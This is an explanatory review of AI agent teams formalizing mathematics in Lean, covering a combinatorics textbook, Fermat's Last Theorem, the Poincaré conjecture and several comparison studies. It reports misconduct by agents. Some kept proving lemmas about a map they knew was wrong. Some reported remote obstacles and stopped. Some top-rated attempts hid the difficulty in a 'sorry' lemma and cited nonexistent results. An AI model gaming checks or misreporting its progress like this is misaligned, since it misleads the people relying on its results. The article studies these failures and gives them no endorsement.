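The Bender–Knuth involution was the hardest part of the project, and the agents defined it incorrectly twice. It acts on semistandard tableaux, which are grids of numbers that never decrease along a row and always increase down a column. For a chosen number k, it changes some k's to k + 1 and some (k + 1)'s to k, swapping how many times each number appears. Mathematicians use it to show that a Schur polynomial stays the same when its variables are swapped. The textbook takes five pages to define the map and prove that the result is still a semistandard tableau.

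Take k = 1. Where a 1 stands directly above a 2, both stay as they are. All other 1s and 2s are free. In each row, the free entries consist of some 1s followed by some 2s, and the map exchanges the two amounts. One 1 and three 2s should therefore become three 1s and one 2:

```
correct map:                1 2 2 2  →  1 1 1 2
change every free entry:    1 2 2 2  →  2 1 1 1
change the last two 2s:     1 2 2 2  →  1 2 1 1
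```

One of the agents' definitions, intended for the first few columns of a tableau, changed every free entry. The other applied to whole rows and changed the right number of 2s, but from the wrong end. Both definitions can produce rows that decrease.

The project's documentation records another mistake in the rule for which entries must stay. An early version protected a 1 only if there was another 1 directly above it. That never happens in a semistandard tableau, so the rule protected nothing, and a column with 1 above 2 could turn into 2 above 1.

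Lean accepted these definitions and proofs about them, because many of the expected lemmas were true. The crudest version changes every free entry. Even so, it swaps the number of 1s with the number of 2s, leaves all other numbers alone, and restores the original grid when applied twice. It fails only because the resulting grid may not be semistandard.

Provers proved the true lemmas. When a lemma was false, they left comments, opened issues and even gave counterexamples, but none worked out how to fix the underlying definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the prompts overemphasized finishing the next proof and that reviewers were too protective of existing code. If so, every lemma proved about the wrong map made that map harder to replace.

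The errors came to light because the theorems that use the map require its result to be semistandard. Composition can catch this kind of mistake, but here it did so slowly. The agents had a counterexample long before they fixed the map, and in the meantime they kept adding proofs about the wrong one.

The agents eventually corrected both versions, and Lean has accepted a proof that the whole-row map produces semistandard tableaux and is its own inverse. The explanations around the code are less reliable. *The Littlewood-Richardson Rule* still begins its explanation of the map with the old rule, which protects nothing. The project's website, *Formalization Blueprint for “An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics” by Darij Grinberg*, explains the mathematics in English beside the Lean code. It describes a rule that pairs each free 2 with the nearest unpaired 1 to its left and changes the entries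 left over. In the row 1 2 2 2, this rule changes the last two 2s, which is the error that the agents had removed from the code. The Lean definition beside it is correct, so anyone who uses the website to check the code against the book has to check the English too.

### Unwanted proofs, blocked agents and a crowded queue

Agents also spent time on theorems that nobody had asked for. The textbook cites some results without proof and mentions others in passing, and the agents had instructions to leave these alone. But once an agent wrote such a statement in Lean, with a `sorry` and no note that the book only cites it, provers treated it like any other gap. For example, agents began to build a theory of Pfaffians, a relative of determinants, to prove Kasteleyn's formula, which counts the ways to cover a rectangle with dominoes. No target needed that theory. Such work was often harder than the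 assignment, because the book gave no proof to translate.

A `sorry` clearly marks a missing proof, but it does not show whether anyone wants that proof. The list of targets was supposed to show which proofs were wanted, but some agents ignored it.

The issue tracker created a different problem. When the instructions required agents to document what was blocking them, many reported some distant obstacle and did nothing more. Gloeckle and colleagues call these agents "LLM bureaucrats". With looser instructions, agents showed more initiative but duplicated code and followed conflicting conventions.

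Better scheduling might have prevented many of the blocked runs. Agents often recorded dependencies between tasks without being told to, but the system did not use these notes. It put blocked tasks back in the queue whether or not the obstacle was gone. *AutoformBot* (2026), a later Meta project on 26 textbooks, considers dependencies when it assigns tasks.

The merge queue became a bottleneck because it handled one pull request at a time. While a pull request waited, others changed main, so it might no longer be compatible when its turn came. The agent then had to update its work and rejoin the queue. Some agents gave up and opened an issue, which brought in a maintainer, whose pull request joined the same queue. More agents could therefore make the delay worse. Amdahl's law applies here too, since the team did not merge in parallel. Mathlib's maintainers have software that tests several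 changes together and looks for the faulty change only if the batch fails. The researchers consider this a better solution.

### Human intervention and checks

The researchers watched the run and intervened a few times. They rewrote prompts, added new kinds of agents, changed the review rules and fixed the software. One new prompt, for example, started a clean-up phase in which agents removed unnecessary material.

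The agents assigned to look for project-wide problems missed the deeper ones, apparently because their task was too broad to examine anything closely. So the researchers paused the run several times and had separate agents report on every remaining target, its unfinished dependencies and whatever was blocking it. They sometimes asked these agents to investigate further when something looked wrong. These agents then opened issues for the team to work on after the restart. In the last stage of the run, a larger share of the work succeeded.

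Gloeckle and colleagues call their input negligible and say they purposely did not study the proofs. This seems accurate for their mathematical contribution. But they also decided which problems to pursue and when to stop the run, and it is unclear whether the agents would have finished without those decisions.

They also checked key statements and definitions by hand, though they do not report how many, and they acknowledge that some may not match the book. For example, the book proves that multiplying a nonzero polynomial by the Vandermonde determinant, which is also a polynomial, never gives zero, whatever commutative ring the coefficients come from. The Lean version covers only rings in which two nonzero elements never multiply to zero. The website acknowledges that this is a shortcut. The code's documentation instead justifies the restriction by saying that the lemma may fail without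 it, but the book's proof shows that the lemma holds for every commutative ring.

The later audit by Meek and colleagues suggests that there are many more differences. A language model compared 1,438 of the project's statements with the book and judged that 253 of them (18%) did not match. The usual checks for unfinished work would not have revealed these differences, since the audit found five remaining `sorry`s, all in exercises, and no unnecessary axioms. The 18% is a rough figure. Two of the researchers reviewed 20 of the model's judgments on their own project and disagreed with two of the ten reported mismatches, but they did not do a similar review for this textbook.

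### Evidence from a single run

This one run is enough to show that agents can formalize a book of this length, at least when the book has complete proofs and Mathlib supplies the background. It also shows that a project can compile after every merge and still contain wrong definitions. It is much weaker evidence about what made the agents succeed.

Gloeckle and colleagues credit standard software practices such as version control, review and the issue tracker with largely solving the coordination problem. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the run without any of these practices. They also changed prompts, agent roles and software along the way, so the improvement in the last stage could have several causes. A different model might have needed more or less structure.

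Even without a second run, the records might show how many of the rejected changes were caught by Lean. Some pull requests failed to compile, while others compiled and then failed review. If most failed to compile, the build check probably kept many of the bad changes out of main. If most failed at review, the project depended heavily on the judgment of its AI reviewers. The published results report both kinds of failure together.

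## Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture formalized by agent teams

Anthropic's agents attempted Fermat's Last Theorem several times, always using Lean as the checker but sharing the work in different ways. These attempts therefore allow a closer look at organization than the textbook did. According to the theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. That proof is 129 pages long and relies on large areas of number theory that Mathlib did not cover.

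A human project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem was already under way. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has £1 million to formalize a more modern proof over five years, and he promised the funder only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog.

### Early attempts without a shared graph

Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, adds that agents duplicated one another's work.

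The agents did prove theorems, though. According to Anthropic, code from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, the repetitive text that software generates. The final proof has about 10.5 million lines without boilerplate, so more than 700,000 of them came from the failed attempts. That is over five times the length of the whole textbook project.

Those lines were good enough to keep. But an agent also needs to know which results already exist, which ones the main theorem still requires, and who is working on them, which it can't learn from Lean's check of a single proof.

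### Prove2Me's graph, files and descriptions

Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, which divides it into cards. Each card holds one theorem statement, and its proof once Lean has accepted it. A dependency graph connects each theorem to those its proof cites. Since a proof may cite unproved theorems, any agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, each with its own card. Other agents could query the platform for open cards that were ready to work on.

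Lean's proof checks keep this graph up to date. When an agent proves the last open statement beneath a theorem, the platform marks that theorem as proved, along with any theorem above it that has nothing else open. At about 10 p.m. on 17 August 2026, Claude agents proved the last open statement in the Fermat project. Within seconds, the "proved" mark had spread up through two of the deepest parts of the argument to Fermat's Last Theorem. No agent had to report its own progress, so a false or exaggerated report could not mislead the others about what was finished.

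The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files. A small example shows why this helps:

```lean
-- File 1: a statement
theorem child (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by sorry

-- File 2: a larger statement
theorem parent (n : Nat) : 0 + (0 + n) = n := by sorry

-- File 3: a proof of the larger statement
import Theorems.Thm_child

theorem solution (n : Nat) : 0 + (0 + n) = n := by
  rw [child, child]
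```

Every proof on the platform is named `solution` and must match the statement on its card exactly. The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal with an equation, here the one in `child`. To check file 3, Lean needs the statement of `child` but not its proof. When somebody proves `child`, the proof goes into a fourth file, and nobody has to recompile file 3. In an ordinary Lean project, a statement and its proof share a file, so changing only the proof would still trigger the recompiling that *Prove2Me* cites as a cause of crowded merge queues in projects like the textbook.

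Each card also has a description in ordinary language. The platform instructs agents to search these descriptions before they post a new statement, and credits the author of a statement when other proofs import it. Anthropic thinks this reuse led to a simpler proof.

### Eleven days in August

The successful run took 11 days. Dozens of agents, using an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and generated about six billion output tokens. That is roughly 440 lines and 200,000 tokens for each theorem in the final proof.

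Fewer than 3% of the proved theorems went unused. The textbook agents had worked on theories that no target needed. The graph probably helped prevent that here, since each card existed because some larger proof cited it. But the 3% figure excludes failed attempts and statements that the agents abandoned before proving.

Humans wrote no mathematics or Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. In an ordinary Prove2Me project, a person approves the main lemmas in advance, but here the agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group designed the platform, occasionally suggested priorities. For example, he suggested that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and that the agents finish Mazur's theorem soon.

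Such advice was useful because the graph recorded which statements were open but not how hard they were. The agents estimated difficulty in days, weeks or months, and Anthropic's timeline shows that these estimates were often far off. On day 4, an agent noticed that a lemma listed as a few days' work depended on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which was expected to take months. On the morning of day 5, the estimate in the shared plan for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem was still one to three weeks, but the agents finished it that evening. On day 10, an agent took just over two hours to complete a step that another agent had estimated would take weeks, mostly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

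The graph also could not show whether an open statement was true, and the agents' reviews of one another's statements sometimes missed errors. About 90 minutes before the end of the run, an agent objected to a lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer had assumed that two things must be equal if multiplying each by r gives the same result. This is false for the geometric objects in the lemma, just as it is for hours on a clock face, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The reviewer rechecked the argument, agreed with the objection and decided to post a correction.

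Nobody can edit a card, so a false statement has to be replaced and any proof that cited it revised. This can still be quick. On day 9, the agents found a false statement at about 10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved everything in that branch before 1 p.m. In their notes, they call one theorem in the branch "v6", presumably its sixth version.

Working on each card separately caused a different kind of duplication. The proof files contain about 533,000 small lemmas that they do not share, or 18 for each of the 29,511 theorems on cards. Claude, which Anthropic asked to assess the finished proof, reported that roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. About a fifth of the lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The search tool could find cards, but not lemmas inside another agent's proof.

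When the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent told the team to describe it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", meaning the recompilation described earlier. Buzzard later compiled the code as well. He considers the result mathematically uninformative, because number theorists already trusted the proof, but important as evidence of how much agents can now formalize.

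### A thousand agents and a database

In November 2026 Anthropic repeated the feat without Prove2Me and without a researcher's directions. Martin describes the new team, which had one lead agent and 999 helpers, all using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Under their instructions, the lead was to split the problem into parts and assign them, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The agents had to work out the rest of the organization themselves.

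Each agent had its own virtual machine, with a command line, a file editor, Lean and Mathlib. In earlier tests, about 100 agents shared one machine, which ran short of memory, disk space or processing power so often that Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half the runs. For security, the agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed what the team did.

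Each agent wrote its proofs on its own Git branch and then submitted them to the main branch, where a grader checked them. Agents used a shared Postgres database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Anthropic chose a database because it can handle entries from 1,000 agents at once and because Claude can already use one.

The database is a less reliable record than the Prove2Me graph in that its entries contain whatever agents wrote, while Prove2Me counts a theorem as proved only after Lean accepts a proof. For certainty, an agent could check the main branch instead.

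The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as in August, and its proof was a seventh as long. The approximate figures below follow from those ratios. The August figure for tokens per agent is based on reading "dozens" as fewer than 100 agents.

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 262 hours | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens per hour, whole team | 23 million | 70 million |
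| Tokens per hour, each agent | over 230,000 | 70,000 |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 1.9 million |

The November team was about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens and produced them three times as quickly. The team was at least ten times as large, so each agent produced fewer tokens per hour on average. Perhaps many helpers were waiting for an assignment or for Lean to compile, although the newer model may also have generated text at a different speed.

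The November proof is shorter only partly because it has less copying. Without its boilerplate and duplicated lines, the August proof would still have about 8 million lines, more than four times as many as the November one.

Much of the saving may come from what Anthropic gave the agents at the start. They received 60 formal statements (the final theorem and 59 milestones toward it), each with a one-line description. They also received the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had proved. In August, the agents had to write such statements and definitions themselves and sometimes got them wrong. During the November run, the software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to continue.

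The milestones replaced part of what the upper levels of the Prove2Me graph had provided in August, because they divided the theorem into pieces that were known to fit the route. The November run therefore shows that a strong enough model can succeed without Prove2Me when it has a plan. It is not evidence that the same team would have succeeded if given only the final theorem.

### Mathematicians and milestones in the Poincaré project

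People had a much larger role in the formalization of the Poincaré conjecture, which a team based mostly in Beijing completed around the end of September 2026. The conjecture concerns three-dimensional spaces that are finite in extent and have no edge. If every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere. Perelman proved this in 2002 and 2003 using Ricci flow, a process that gradually evens out the curvature of a space. Qin, Liao and colleagues (2026) produced a separate formalization at about the same time, in *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture*.

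In the Beijing project, three AI engineers and a group of mathematicians began in May by having agents formalize background material, often a whole chapter at a time. According to *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, this produced roughly 500,000 lines of Lean, but progress was slow and the code was poorly organized. A task such as "formalize this chapter" has no precise end, so agents could add valid proofs for a long time while no one could tell how much closer they were to the conjecture. Mathematicians reviewed the code only after the agents had written it, which was too late to influence the task.

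In September the team started again with about 90 milestones, taken from John Morgan and Gang Tian's book-length account of the proof. Each milestone had a statement in Lean, the definitions it needed and a list of earlier results its proof could use. Mathematicians reviewed the statements before or while the agents proved them. An engineer claimed a milestone in the shared repository and set agents to work on it. A bot compiled each submitted proof and merged it if it passed.

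This arrangement prevented some of the problems seen in the textbook project, where three agents had each defined N-partitions. If several milestones needed the same foundations, a single owner built them. Agents also could not change a milestone's statement to make it easier to prove. If a statement seemed wrong, they had to report it to the mathematicians, who decided what to do. Work on unaffected milestones continued in the meantime.

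Human experts were particularly useful when agents got stuck. In one case, agents needed a curvature estimate for the points where Ricci flow breaks down. They had a theorem that looked suitable, but it applied only to complete spaces. Mathematicians recognized that the argument needed a local version of the theorem, though the problem had looked like a failure to apply the existing one properly. They gave the agents references and a series of smaller tasks.

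Another milestone concerned two loops that form the edges of an annulus, a ring-shaped surface. The draft relied on the loops winding around a circle the same number of times. Reviewers noticed that this does not guarantee that an annulus connects them, so they required later steps to supply one explicitly. A failed proof attempt alone would not have shown whether the agents needed a better idea or the statement was missing a hypothesis.

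The main phase took slightly more than two weeks and produced about 3.2 million lines of code. The team later removed about 400,000 of them, an eighth of the total, which had compiled but were not needed for the final theorem. Nearly half of the remaining code is background, including about 650,000 lines on smooth structures, a subject that Morgan and Tian cover in a footnote.

The remaining 2.8 million lines come to about 31,000 per milestone, which happens to be almost the same ratio as in the November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In both projects, a small number of fixed statements was enough to guide a very large amount of code that nobody had to read line by line.

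### Which part did which job

Lean's verdict had the same role in all three successful projects, but they handled the other jobs differently:

| Job | Fermat, August | Fermat, November | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping out invalid proofs | Lean, for each card | Lean and a grader on the main branch | Lean, run by the merge bot |
| Recording what was finished | Dependency graph | Database and Git | Shared repository and dependency graph |
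| Choosing what to do next | Agents, with occasional advice from Peng | Lead agent | Engineers |
| Settling the main intermediate statements | Agents wrote and reviewed them | Anthropic supplied them | GPT-6-Astra wrote them and mathematicians reviewed them |

The checker's verdict let the teams merge millions of lines without people judging the proofs. It also made the records trustworthy. Without a checker, a dependency graph would contain only a plan and unverified progress reports, and a single false report near the bottom could affect everything above it.

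But the early Fermat attempts and the first Poincaré effort also used Lean, and both stalled. This is these projects' best evidence that a verdict alone is not enough to coordinate a large team. Both groups succeeded after they kept better records of unfinished work and divided the proof into statements with clear endpoints. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* concludes that adding stronger or more numerous agents to a badly structured project can eventually create so many inconsistencies that the team has to start over.

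DAPLab goes further and argues that the environments agents work in "matter as much as the models themselves." DAPLab has a stake in this conclusion. The November run also counts against a strong version of it, because a newer model managed without the specialized platform. But Anthropic gave that model a shared database, a chain of command and 59 milestones, so the run hardly shows that the environment is unimportant.

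### Different models and different starting points

Several things differ at once in each of these comparisons. Between August and November, Anthropic changed the model, the number of agents, the tools and the starting material, and any of these could explain much of the drop in token use.

The early Fermat attempts are a closer comparison for the August run, but the August agents had both Prove2Me and a new system for running the team, and they could reuse code from the failed attempts. They also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an older formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for "regular" primes. Buzzard notes that the main argument in the August proof works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. The smaller odd primes are all regular, so the older formalization covers them.

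The Poincaré team's second attempt likewise inherited sources, a written outline of the proof, and months of experience from the first. It probably had better models too. Projects on Prove2Me in June and July used GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, while the Poincaré team used GPT-6-Astra and Fable 5.1 for its main phase. The team believes the milestones were the main reason for the improvement, and it may well be right, but it did not try the old workflow with the new models.

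The Poincaré project is even harder to compare with either Fermat run. The theorems belong to different fields, and the Poincaré team had to build much more of the geometry it needed, while the August agents could draw on existing Lean work in number theory. The costs are also hard to compare. The Poincaré team spent about $25,000, of which $20,000 went on flat-rate AI subscriptions and the rest on servers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the output of the November run would cost about $80,000 at the public rate. The text the agents read would cost extra, and in the textbook project that was by far the larger expense.

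Smaller projects on Prove2Me raise the same problem. Six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalized *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty, in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines for about $400. The algebraic combinatorics textbook took 30,000 agent runs and about $100,000 to produce 130,000 lines. These costs are not directly comparable because the books, the models and the methods of pricing were all different. *Prove2Me* acknowledges that its figures cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of newer models. Doing so would require an experiment that keeps the model fixed and changes only the system around it, which *Prove2Me* leaves to future work.

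## Controlled comparisons of verdicts, explanations and team designs

### Three reasons for a failed proof

Several research groups have run such comparisons on single theorems, which take little enough compute that the same model can try them again in a different system. *Maestro* is the most relevant of these studies because its agents explain their failures to one another.

In many earlier systems, a prover that fails reports only that it failed, and the system splits the lemma into smaller ones. A prover in Maestro also reports what it tried, why that didn't work, which extra facts would help, and whether the problem seems to be in the lemma or the wider plan. If the lemma seems false, the prover supplies a counterexample that it has checked in Lean. A coordinator reads all the reports and can change any part of the proof except the original statement.

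Sometimes the lemma is true and the plan is sound, but the prover lacks an idea it needs. The coordinator can then have a prover try again with a hint, such as the method that worked on a similar lemma or a warning about the gap that made the last attempt fail. If several provers lack the same fact, the coordinator adds it once as a new lemma. None of the paper's three case studies follows such a retry, so it is hard to judge how good the hints are.

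In other cases the claim is false. In one task, agents had to write a push–relabel program, which computes the largest possible flow through a network, and prove that it meets a specification. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the textbook algorithm, and it passed every test. But the specification and the textbook handle duplicate connections differently. Provers got stuck on some lemmas, and one agent found a network on which the program violates the specification. The coordinator concluded that the fault was in the program rather than the proof, and sent the counterexample to the agent that wrote the code. With Opus 5, the system then proved the repaired program correct.

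A flawed plan is harder to recognize, because many of its lemmas may be true. One problem in FATE-X, a benchmark of 100 advanced algebra problems, asks for a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, which concerns whether certain rings always have a finite set of generators. The usual construction begins with a curve in the plane, and Fable 5 chose one that did not work. When two lemmas failed, the coordinator traced both failures to the curve and replaced it with a simpler one. It threw out 22 lemmas, 19 of them already proved, kept the six that did not depend on the curve and added 11 new ones. The proof was complete 1.4 hours later. The textbook agents, by contrast, kept adding proofs about a wrong map long after they had a counterexample to it.

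### Gains over a single coding agent

The researchers tested Maestro with four models on ten benchmarks, seven in mathematics and three in software verification. For comparison, each model also worked alone in its developer's own coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, with added instructions for Lean. Neither setup had web access. These are some of the results for Opus 5:

| Benchmark | Theorems | Proved by Claude Code | Proved by Maestro |
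|---|---|---|---|
| arXivLean, June 2026 (recent research papers) | 48 | 19 | 34 |
| FormalQualBench (PhD qualifying exams) | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| FATE-X | 100 | 73 | 90 |
| PutnamBench (undergraduate competition) | 672 | 667 | 669 |

The other three models also proved more of the June arXivLean theorems with Maestro, by margins of 7 to 14. When the researchers repeated the hardest benchmarks with two of the models, Maestro's worst run always beat the coding agent's best.

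The PutnamBench result provides little evidence about coordination. Maestro solved many more problems than the 597 solved by Goedel-Architect, an earlier system, but the two used different models, and Claude Code alone came within two problems of Maestro. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public proof service, reports solving 670 with an open-weight model. There was also almost no room for a higher score, since Maestro showed that two of the three remaining statements are false. One of these two false statements was meant to say that f(1/2) is irrational, but its author typed `f 1/2`, which Lean reads as f(1) divided by 2.

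To measure the cost, the researchers ran the coding agent three times on each FATE-X problem and Maestro once, and counted output tokens. With Fable 5, the medians for the problems that Maestro solved were:

| Coding agent's record | Coding agent | Maestro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three runs | 96,000 (one run) | 113,000 |
| Solved in one or two runs | 543,000 (three runs) | 482,000 |
| Never solved | not reported | 2.0 million |

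On problems of medium difficulty, Maestro therefore generates no more tokens than three ordinary attempts. Maestro proved nine of the 16 problems that the coding agent never solved, but extra computation could account for some of that gain, since there is no token count for the coding agent. The token counts also leave out the text that agents read.

Another experiment removed the coordinator. Provers no longer diagnosed their failures, and a planner split each failed lemma into smaller ones. On FATE-X, this version proved 76 theorems with Fable 5 and 72 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The coding agents had proved 77 and 70, so splitting lemmas added little by itself. The full system proved 91 and 84.

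The experiment shows less clearly what does improve the result, because it removed the diagnoses, the coordinator and the freedom to revise the plan all at once. A coordinator told only which lemmas failed might still do quite well, since it has the whole proof and can detect that two failed lemmas depend on the same curve. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the extra computation, because *Maestro* gives no token count for the reduced version.

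### A simple loop with the same models

A single agent can do about as well on some of the same benchmarks. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, describe a loop in which one agent edits a Lean file and sees the errors and unfinished goals after every edit. When a submitted proof fails, a language model summarizes the progress and the lessons so far, and the agent continues from the same file with that summary. There is no coordinator and no required plan. The table sets the results beside those from *Maestro*:

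| Benchmark and model | Coding agent | h1 | Maestro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-X, Opus 4.8 | 54 | 83 | 79, plus 5 disproved |
| FATE-X, GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 90 | 84, plus 6 disproved |
| FormalQualBench, Opus 4.8 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| FormalQualBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 14 | 15 |

The h1 loop can also accept disproofs, so the fairest comparison on FATE-X may be with Maestro's combined totals. On those totals, the two systems score almost the same. Small differences between them mean little because they ran in separate studies with different budgets and settings, but the gap between either system and an ordinary coding agent is large.

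Moalla and colleagues' own tests suggest that much of that gap comes from the prompt, tools and loop around the model. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 63 FATE-X problems, 73 with h1's prompt and Lean tools, and 83 with the full h1 loop. A coding agent can stop early or give up after a rejection, while h1 keeps it working until it succeeds or runs out of money. Some of Maestro's advantage on these two benchmarks probably has the same source and little to do with coordination.

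This may not hold for harder work. Moalla and colleagues did not test h1 on arXivLean, where Maestro made some of its largest gains. They also note that h1 works on a single file, whereas a project the size of Fermat's Last Theorem needs parallel agents that share intermediate results.

### Four agents on nine Erdős problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind compared simple and elaborate agent designs on unsolved problems. The most elaborate agent attempted 353 open problems from a catalog of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, excluding the money spent on the other 344.

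They then tried three simpler agents on the nine solved problems. In the basic agent, provers work separately, each alternating between writing and checking, reading Lean's error messages, and leaving notes for its next session. The second can also call AlphaProof, a system trained specifically to write Lean proofs. The third instead lets provers build on one another's unfinished attempts. The full agent has both additions.

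Evolutionary search shares unfinished proof attempts and develops the most promising ones further. Lean's accept-or-reject verdict can't show which of two incomplete proofs is better, because Lean accepts neither. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper language model rank the attempts by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted the rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess.

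The raters sometimes gave high marks to attempts that had made little real progress. On problems that the full agent failed to solve, its top-rated attempts often hid the whole difficulty in one lemma that restated the theorem and ended in `sorry`, even when the agent was told not to do this. Other highly rated attempts cited "established results" that did not exist. Lean accepted none of these attempts as a finished proof.

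The basic agent solved all nine problems. It was about twice as cost-efficient as the full agent on most of them, but on problems 125 and 138 the full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much. The basic agent's success depended on the model, since it solved none of the nine with either of two smaller models. AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

This comparison probably favors the full agent, because the researchers chose only problems it had solved. It can't show which of the other 344 the basic agent might have solved. The estimates for the two designs with shared attempts come from only ten runs per problem, and costs varied a lot between runs.

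Moalla and colleagues later tried h1 on six of the nine problems with the same model. On five of them, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full agent. On the sixth, problem 125, all 16 attempts ended because Lean timed out. The full agent had solved that problem, so an elaborate design still has an advantage on at least one hard problem.

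The experiment supports the claim that a strong model with Lean's ordinary output can often prove a hard theorem without any teammates. It does not show that a bare verdict is enough for most proofs, because the basic agent also has Lean's error messages and its own notes, which contain much more information than "rejected". Nor does the verdict coordinate the provers, since they share nothing and each uses it only to check whether its own proof is finished.

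### Teams without a proof checker

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents work together without a proof checker. The latest version covers 260 configurations, up from 180, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a team structure. The tasks include financial analysis, web research, office work, programming and a planning game based on Minecraft. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, so any gain had to come from how the team used it.

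| Structure | Tasks solved | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, answers simply joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator and direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, drawn from the agents' logs, of how far errors spread and create extra work. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Separate agents failed 63% of tasks and a single agent failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for the other coordination measures, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success. The orchestrator's review seemed to limit the spread of errors, but a team with an orchestrator solved no more tasks than one agent.

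The effect of a team depended much more on the task. In financial analysis, an orchestrated team scored 63%, against 35% for a single agent. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found. In the planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. For example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, though only the third job was necessary. Each message between them used part of a small budget.

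On programming tasks, teams scored 2% to 15% below a single agent. Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They treat this as a tendency rather than a confirmed effect, because the evidence weakens when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

Each step of a finished formal proof depends on earlier ones, as in the planning game. But a team that writes down its lemmas in advance can divide the work more as it would in the financial task.

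Kim and colleagues' results don't show how much a proof checker would have helped, because none of their teams had one. Their main comparison also used small teams and averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, though a further test used up to nine agents. With a fixed token budget, each added agent leaves fewer tokens for the rest. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though this measures efficiency rather than success. The Fermat teams were far larger and had billions of tokens available, so neither study shows where their limit lies.

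### Missing definitions and lemmas in AutoformBench

A coordinator can divide a proof only into pieces that someone can build. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability on 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Experts wrote and reviewed the formal statements. An agent had to supply the proofs, and any necessary definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacked, for at most $200 per theorem.

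GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, completed 281 tasks. Supporting definitions and lemmas made up 94% of the proof code in its solutions, and the required proofs made up the rest. Nearly three-quarters of the solutions introduced new definitions. When a task took Astra more code, usually fewer of the other models could solve it, while the field of mathematics made little difference. The Poincaré project also needed a lot of background code.

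The results also suggest that a team gains little from mixing models. Between them, the nine models solved 282 tasks, only one more than Astra alone. Repeating a run helped about as little. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 in each of three runs and 45 different tasks across all three, far fewer than if the runs had been independent. However, the attempts were separate, and a team that shares lemmas might do better.

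AutoformBench does not test how agents share definitions. Each theorem has its own workspace, so an agent cannot reuse a definition from another task or clash with another agent's version of it. The benchmark also does not test whether agents would write the right theorem statements, because experts wrote them.

### Removing Lean's feedback

Arnal and colleagues also took tools away from agents on the same 72 tasks. Normally an agent could test fragments of Lean in a scratchpad and compile its whole solution. The final grading worked the same way in every case.

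| Tools for running Lean | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36 to 38 | 43 or 44 |
| No scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| No compiling of the whole solution | 24 | 39 |
| Neither | 1 | 4 |

Either tool could partly replace the other, but agents with neither almost always failed. This is strong evidence that agents need to run Lean while they work. It doesn't show whether they need the verdict, the error messages or both, because removing both tools took away the verdict and the error messages together.

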